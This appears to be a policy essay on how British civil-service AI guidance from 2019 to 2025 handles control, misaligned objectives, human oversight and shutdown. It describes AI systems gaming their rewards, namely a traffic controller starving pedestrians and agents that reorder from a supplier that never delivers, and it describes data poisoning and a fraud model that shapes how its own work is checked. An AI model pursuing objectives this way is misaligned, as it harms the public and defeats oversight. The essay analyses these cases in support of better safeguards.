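Britain is where it is easiest to check whether the guidance of 2016 to 2021 shaped later guidance, because the Alan Turing Institute kept writing for officials and recorded its sources. The British government also published two general guides in 2025. In the second, it told teams to build in ways for an AI system to slow down or stop, which officials had left out of the short 2019 guide. It did not bring back Leslie's question about whether a prediction target fairly translates a project's aim.

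### From one handbook to eight workbooks

Leslie promised in the 2019 handbook that a workbook with case studies would follow shortly, but it took about four years. The National AI Strategy of 2021 recommended updating and expanding the handbook, and the Office for Artificial Intelligence helped pay for the work. *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) introduced the result, a series of eight workbooks for civil servants.

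The evidence that the new series grew out of the handbook is very strong. Leslie led the new team, and an office that had worked on the handbook helped fund the revision. The series cites the handbook as the source of the governance framework it uses throughout.

The workbooks have a very different format from the handbook. Some civil servants become "AI Ethics Champions" and run workshops for their colleagues, using copies with instructions for facilitators. Most of the workbooks pair a subject with a public service, such as fairness with health care, safety with transport and accountability with education. The new format is a sensible response to the handbook's main weakness, that a busy official might never reach the useful pages.

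In the first exercise, which takes 35 minutes, staff draw what they think AI is and mark how confident they are that they understand it. They return to the drawing at the end. The exercise is a harmless way to start a conversation, but a department should not treat the answers as a measure of skill, since the caseworkers in Los Angeles had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was.

It is harder to tell how many people have used the series. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute produces public sector tools for ethical AI*, Leslie said that the 2019 guidance was now widely used, but Leslie wrote it. The institute also offered a workshop on the series to the Data and AI Ethics Community, a network for public-sector staff, on 27 February 2025. The workshop was an hour long, which is enough time to introduce the eight workbooks but not to practise using them.

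### What the workbooks kept

The introductory workbook still discusses wrong goals, but mainly as a cause of discrimination. Leslie and colleagues explain that a team must decide what its model will predict, and they call an indirect measure of the outcome it wants a "measurable proxy". They warn that choosing such proxies can introduce biases that lead to discriminatory harm. This warning would give a hospital team good reason to question cost as a measure of illness. It would be less help to a team whose proxy harmed every group equally, although Leslie and colleagues also ask for a thorough account of unintended consequences.

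They keep the handbook's concern about staff who defer to a system, and they describe a cause that training would not remove. An employee may follow a recommendation they believe is wrong because they fear being held liable for departing from it. An agency can fix this only by changing how it treats people who overrule the system.

The workbook's pages on reinforcement learning omit the earlier warning about rewards. They explain how rewards work, using the example of a self-driving car that practises in a simulation, but not how rewards can go wrong. The workbook also leaves out the handbook's advice on override and shutdown.

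The same warning disappeared from the short guide in 2019, when officials cut 73 pages to six. This time the person who wrote the warning was in charge, and it was most likely left out because the series has a separate workbook on safety. *AI Safety in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2024) is organised around reliability, performance, robustness and security, which are very close to the four objectives of 2019. The handbook had treated badly directed rewards as a threat to robustness, so the subject fits naturally in that workbook. But control is still not an objective in its own right, and officials who take only the introductory course would not reach the safety workbook.

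The Alan Turing Institute illustrates the online version of the safety course with an AI system controlling the traffic lights at a junction. This would be a good example for teaching misalignment. If the system earned a reward for every car that crossed, it could score very well by never letting pedestrians cross, and its designers would see excellent figures for traffic flow. They would find the fault only if they compared the reward with the junction's purpose.

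### Four ways to involve a nurse

The introductory workbook sets out four degrees of automation, using a model that decides whether patients qualify for emergency care in an overcrowded hospital.

| Term | What happens when the model rejects a patient |
|---|---|
| Full automation | The hospital turns the patient away without anyone checking |
| Human on the loop | A nurse who knows the patient's history decides the model is wrong and overrides it |
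| Human in the loop | A nurse weighs the model's output with other information and decides |
| Human over the loop | The case goes automatically to a nurse, who approves or overrides the result before anyone acts on it |

These three terms all describe checking a decision, so an official who learned the vocabulary from this page would have no term for controlling a system over time. The European Commission's terms also cover supervising a system as it runs and deciding whether to use it. In the workbook's examples, the nurse always deals with one patient, and nobody monitors how many people the hospital is turning away or decides whether it should be using the model.

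The workbook does cover monitoring elsewhere. Teams must check throughout a system's life that it still serves its purpose, and they may have to retire a model that has become less effective. Reduced effectiveness is a good reason to retire a model, but "less effective" does not convey the urgency of stopping an emergency-care model that wrongly rejects patients, which may need to happen within minutes.

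A harder problem arises in one of the workbook's examples of public-sector AI, where a system sorts immigration applications by fraud risk and the result helps determine how much human oversight each application receives. The model therefore influences how closely people check its own work. If it wrongly rates a type of fraudulent application as low risk, staff will check those applications least carefully. The random sample that Engstrom and colleagues proposed would be a good remedy.

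In its short summary of the workbook, The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* adds "rule-based approaches" to the definition of AI. The full workbook covers systems that use statistics or other mathematical techniques. The change is small but useful, because an agency running something like Robodebt, which applied a simple rule to tax records, would find it harder to argue that the advice was about more sophisticated software.

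### The AI Playbook

The UK Government (2025) published its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* on 10 February 2025. It is for the whole public sector and replaces a January 2024 framework on generative AI. Dozens of public bodies contributed, along with the Turing Institute, several universities, and Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft.

The fourth of the Playbook's ten principles is that officials have "meaningful human control at the right stages". Under it, officials should monitor how a system behaves, plan to prevent harm to users, have people validate high-risk decisions, and have strategies for intervening.

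The words "at the right stages" improve on most earlier calls for a human in the loop. The government accepts that nobody can review every chatbot answer before the public sees it. It therefore moves human control to other stages, asking teams to test the product fully before launch, check the live version regularly, and give users a way to report problems that triggers a human review. This is more realistic than asking an employee to approve thousands of messages. It also avoids some of the weaknesses that Green found in human oversight, because a tester can compare many answers with known facts, while a caseworker sees one at a time.

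User reports will not catch every error, though. A claimant who receives a plausible but wrong answer about eligibility may not apply, and the team will not hear about the mistake. Regular checks would therefore have to include questions whose answers the testers already know.

The principle does not define "meaningful", and it leaves further detail to a later section on human oversight. The government covers shutdown under a different principle, on managing a system's life cycle, and tells teams to know how to "securely close it down at the end of its useful life". As in the workbook and the American auditors' framework, this refers to a system that people have finished using.

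### What the Playbook teaches about AI's limits

In 2019 the short guide listed three things that AI generally could not do. The Playbook lists ten limitations, five for AI in general and five for generative AI, including bias, poor data, high costs, invented facts and a lack of expert knowledge. All ten are ways a system can be worse than an official might hope, and the list does not cover systems that are good at pursuing the wrong objective.

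The Playbook also says that AI systems "currently lack reasoning and contextual awareness". This was already doubtful in February 2025 and is more so now. It is also hard to reconcile with the definition of AI that the Playbook quotes from an earlier government paper. That paper describes AI systems as adaptable because they can find new ways to meet the objectives people set, and as autonomous because some can operate without human control. The boat-racing program also found a new way to meet its objective. The definition could help officials understand why objectives need care, but the Playbook uses it only to explain what counts as AI.

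The contrast is sharpest in the passage on agentic AI, the government's term for systems that make decisions and act with minimal human intervention. Here the systems are "capable of understanding their environment". The passage explains how they work through the example of order processing:

1. Several agents collect prices and other market data.
2. Someone asks the system to place an order.
3. The system checks whether its prices are recent.
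4. If they are out of date, it calls on another agent to find the latest ones, without telling anyone.

The government presents this as a simpler way to build powerful systems, because developers can focus on what each agent can do and let the model "figure out the best way" to reach the objective. The passage contains no warning about what happens if the model chooses a bad way.

Suppose, in the same example, that a department asks the agents to buy office chairs as cheaply as possible. They choose a supplier that has very low prices but rarely delivers, and they reorder whenever the chairs fail to arrive, since each order looks cheap. A spending limit, a check on deliveries and an employee with the power to cancel orders would prevent most of the damage. Fifteen months later, Canada's guide on agents asked for a person to confirm any step that spends money, unless the likely impact is low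 and the step is trivial to reverse.

The British passage is understandably brief. It is an introduction in a section on different fields of AI, and few departments can have had much experience with agents when it appeared. But because it introduces officials to systems that act with little human intervention, it is the natural place to tell them that they will need a way to intervene.

### Safety as a principle

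By the end of 2025, the UK Government's advice on control was considerably better. Its *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated on 18 December 2025, is for anyone in the public sector who designs, buys, runs or uses data and AI systems. Safety is one of its seven principles.

The framework defines accuracy, reliability, security and robustness, which the short guide had only named. It also adds protection from harm and "controllability", which it defines as keeping human oversight over a system, including the ability to intervene and to align outcomes with society's values. This definition comes close to covering both loss of control and misalignment in one line of ordinary civil-service guidance, without mentioning superintelligence.

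Several pieces of practical advice support the definition:

- Build in ways for the system to slow down or stop if it behaves in unexpected or unusual ways.
- Use backup components for critical functions, so that the service can continue safely if one part fails.
- Rely on several safety measures, including people who review outputs.
- Try to make the system fail before launch, for example by having one model write prompts designed to trip up another.
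- If the system cannot be made safe enough for its intended use, do not use it for that purpose.

The first item restores what the short guide dropped, and it improves on the handbook because it applies to AI systems in general, not only to reinforcement learning.

However, the signal for stopping is unexpected or unusual behaviour, and the American health software would not have triggered it because it behaved as its developers expected. The framework's pages on society offer a better remedy for such a case, which is for teams to evaluate whether a project is meeting people's needs. An agency needs to ensure that a bad evaluation can also be a reason to stop.

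The framework also defines responsibilities more exactly than earlier British guidance. Each project needs a senior owner for its risks, plus separate people to own the data, maintain its quality, store it, and own the AI's outputs. Accountable people should have the expertise and authority to make necessary changes, which answers a common complaint about human oversight. But a team could fill all five roles without deciding which of these people may switch the system off, or who may do so when none of them is at work.

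The framework recommends that teams have someone verify what language models produce, but gives no advice on automation bias, the tendency to accept that output. It also gives no advice on AI agents, although the Playbook had described them ten months earlier. It does recommend "least privilege", a security rule that gives each user only the access they need, with the stated aim of stopping any one person from having too much control. When an agent is used, the same rule should apply to the software.

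### A different meaning of "proxy"

The framework's section on proxies defines a proxy as a piece of data that reveals a characteristic such as race or age, as a postcode may do. Teams should look for such data and consider whether they introduce bias. Like the question that Canada's staff drafted in 2024, this checks a model's inputs and not its target, so it does not supply the advice that the short guide omitted.

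The government's advice on measuring fairness would not have caught the problem in the health software either. For projects that classify cases, it suggests comparing error rates between groups. The health software would probably have done well on such a test, because it predicted costs almost equally well for Black and White patients. The test reveals the harm only if the team measures errors against how ill patients were rather than what they cost, and a team that had thought to do that would already have found the fault.

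Other parts of the framework could help an attentive team notice that a model uses cost as a proxy for need. Under the framework, the team should write down the project's aims in plain language before choosing a technical solution, and ask suppliers what assumptions they have built into a product. An honest supplier might disclose the proxy. The framework also suggests measures of success, including shorter waiting times and the number of people who receive support. These measures are also proxies, so officials would need to check that people were receiving useful support.

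The framework's main example of a system learning the wrong behaviour is a case of sabotage. A company asks volunteers to transcribe recordings for a voice assistant, and a competitor labels thousands of them wrongly. After an update, the assistant turns lights on when people ask it to turn them off. The example explains data poisoning well, but like the OECD's 2019 primer, it may leave readers thinking that a system goes wrong because somebody has interfered with it, when the more common danger is that its owners chose the wrong target.

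The table compares what the introductory workbook and the two government guides offer on each of the four questions about control.

| | Workbook, 2023 | Playbook, February 2025 | Ethics framework, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control or misalignment | Monitoring that the model still serves its purpose | Notes that AI can operate without human control | Controllability is part of safety |
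| Specification failure | Choosing a target or proxy can lead to discrimination | Be clear about the measures used to judge outputs | State aims plainly, and check for proxies for protected characteristics |
| Human oversight | Four degrees of automation | Control at the right stages, including testing and user reports | Named roles, with expertise and authority |
| Stopping a system | Retirement when a model loses effectiveness | Secure closure at the end of its life | Ways to slow down or stop |

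### How much the framework inherited

Directly below its list of safety concepts, the framework refers readers to the 2019 handbook and the later safety workbook. This shows that the government knew the Turing material and wanted officials to read it.

The shared vocabulary is even stronger evidence. The 2023 workbook asks teams to reflect on their "positionality" and "perspectival limitations", keep a "process log" and care for "biospheric" wellbeing. All four terms appear in the government's framework two years later. Some are common in academic writing, but civil servants are unlikely to have come up with "perspectival limitations" independently.

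The change in the list of principles supports the same conclusion. In October 2023 The Alan Turing Institute noted that the government's data ethics framework had three core principles: transparency, accountability and fairness. The institute's own list added sustainability, safety and data stewardship. By December 2025 the government had added safety and environmental sustainability to its framework, as well as privacy and societal impact.

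The Turing Institute was probably not the only source. The government's short definition of safety says that systems should be "robust, secure and safe" throughout their life cycle, which closely follows the OECD's principle. The advice on slowing or stopping a system appears in a list with backup components and limits on access, shortly before links to cyber security guidance, so it may have come from security engineers who had never read the handbook. Leslie had made the recommendation in a document that the framework cites, but the wording is different and nothing shows that the framework took the advice from that document.

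General material carried over most easily into the government's own text, which includes the four safety objectives, the process log and the broad principles. The more specific question about the target would have taken one line, but it has now been left out twice.

### Language models and auditors

The team started on the workbooks before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the workbooks would probably have existed without it. According to Queen Mary University of London, the series was launched at an event of the AI Fringe, a programme of talks that began around the government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit gave the series an audience, but the team had done most of the writing before then.

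The Playbook grew out of the framework on generative AI, so language models were probably the main reason for writing it. This also helps explain why so many of its warnings are about invented facts and offensive text.

The Department for Business and Trade asked the Turing Institute to adapt its governance framework. According to the institute, the department did so because of recent progress in language models and advice from the Government Internal Audit Agency. Jason Kitcat, the department's director of digital, data and technology, wrote in the foreword that the department was moving from fairly predictable techniques to systems that are much harder to understand.

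The department thus used an existing framework to deal with a new problem, which is probably how most inheritance of this kind happens. An official can ignore a handbook more easily than an auditor who plans to return. The same audit agency later contributed to the Playbook.

### Planning for an emergency

The government's ethics framework contains a good emergency plan, but only for data breaches. Before a breach happens, teams must know who will investigate it, how they will contain it, how they will tell the people affected, and what support they will offer to anyone harmed. According to the framework, even strong safeguards cannot rule out a breach, but handling one well reduces the damage.

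All of this applies equally to an AI system that starts to misbehave, but the framework has no matching plan for that case. An agency could write one by changing a few words. Suppose a model that scores benefit claims begins to reject valid ones. The agency needs to know who will investigate and who can suspend the model during the investigation. To contain the harm, it has to stop any refusal letters not yet sent. It then has to find the people the model has already refused, reopen their claims and pay those who have gone without money. Helping these people may be the largest task, and it is much easier if the agency has recorded which version of the model handled each claim.

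A plan also needs practice. An office could switch off its scoring tool on a normal working day and see whether staff can still process claims by hand. It would learn within hours whether they have the skills, forms and access to records they need. If they cannot manage for a day without the tool, no manager will want to switch it off.

The framework discusses retiring a system when nobody needs the service any longer, when a new system would do more good, or when the old one no longer meets the public's expectations, but it does not list a sudden fault as a reason.

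The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* could also hold such a plan. It contains a guide to assessing risk, a set of questions for finding risks in a project, and a workbook for recording them and the team's planned responses. It builds on the Orange Book, the government's general guidance on risk, and allows teams to use a risk register they already have. Putting AI into ordinary risk management is sensible, because officials know how to use a register and senior managers read it. But a register covers only the risks someone has thought to enter, so the questions matter more than the register itself.

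### Skills and records

Emergency plans depend on people who can recognise a fault, and the Playbook acknowledges a shortage of AI talent. It advises departments to combine new recruits, contractors and training for existing staff. Civil servants can spend up to five days a year on learning of all kinds, and some departments allow more. Research across government in 2023 and 2024 identified five groups of learners, the first being beginners who need to understand basic concepts and risks.

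Contractors can provide missing expertise quickly, but relying on them makes control more fragile. If the only person who understands a model works for a supplier, the department has to ask the supplier whether something is wrong. Departments should at least make sure a permanent employee knows how to suspend the system and run the service without it.

Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central departments and national agencies that serve the public must also publish information about the algorithmic tools they use in decisions. The government encourages local councils to do the same but does not require it. These records help outsiders find out that a system exists. Robodebt's victims would have welcomed that information. The records would help more if each entry named the person who can suspend the tool and gave the date when staff last tested how to do it.

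### The safety institute and the civil service

As well as writing advice for officials, the British government studies misalignment directly. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a research programme called the Alignment Project. One problem it sets for researchers is how to prevent systems from exploiting the reward functions that developers give them. Amodei and colleagues described this exploitation, called reward hacking, in 2016.

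In one of its methods, researchers deliberately create a misaligned system, which they call a "model organism", and use it much as medical researchers use laboratory animals. They might create it through hostile prompts, changes to the model's internal activity as it runs, or reinforcement learning. They then apply a safety method and see whether it removes the bad behaviour. Because they created the fault themselves, they know exactly what a successful method has to fix.

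An agency could use this idea to test its human oversight by planting a fault in a trial version of its fraud model. The Allegheny County study was possible only because such a fault happened by accident.

There is little sign that the institute exchanges ideas of this kind with those who write civil-service guidance. The ethics framework does not mention the institute, although it refers readers to the Information Commissioner, the National Cyber Security Centre, and a guide to autonomous systems from the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. The Playbook's acknowledgements name two units of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology but not the institute, which belonged to the same department. The institute's staff may, however, have commented under the department's name.

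Some separation between the institute's research and the Playbook is reasonable, because the institute studies the most advanced models and most of its research would not help someone choosing a chatbot for a council. But the separation made more sense when officials were buying systems that scored claims and left the rest to people. An official who sets up a group of agents today has to write down what they should achieve, and needs to know that the agents may meet the written goal without doing the job. The institute's researchers are well placed to supply examples of this, and adding a page of examples to the Playbook's passage on agents would be a good start.
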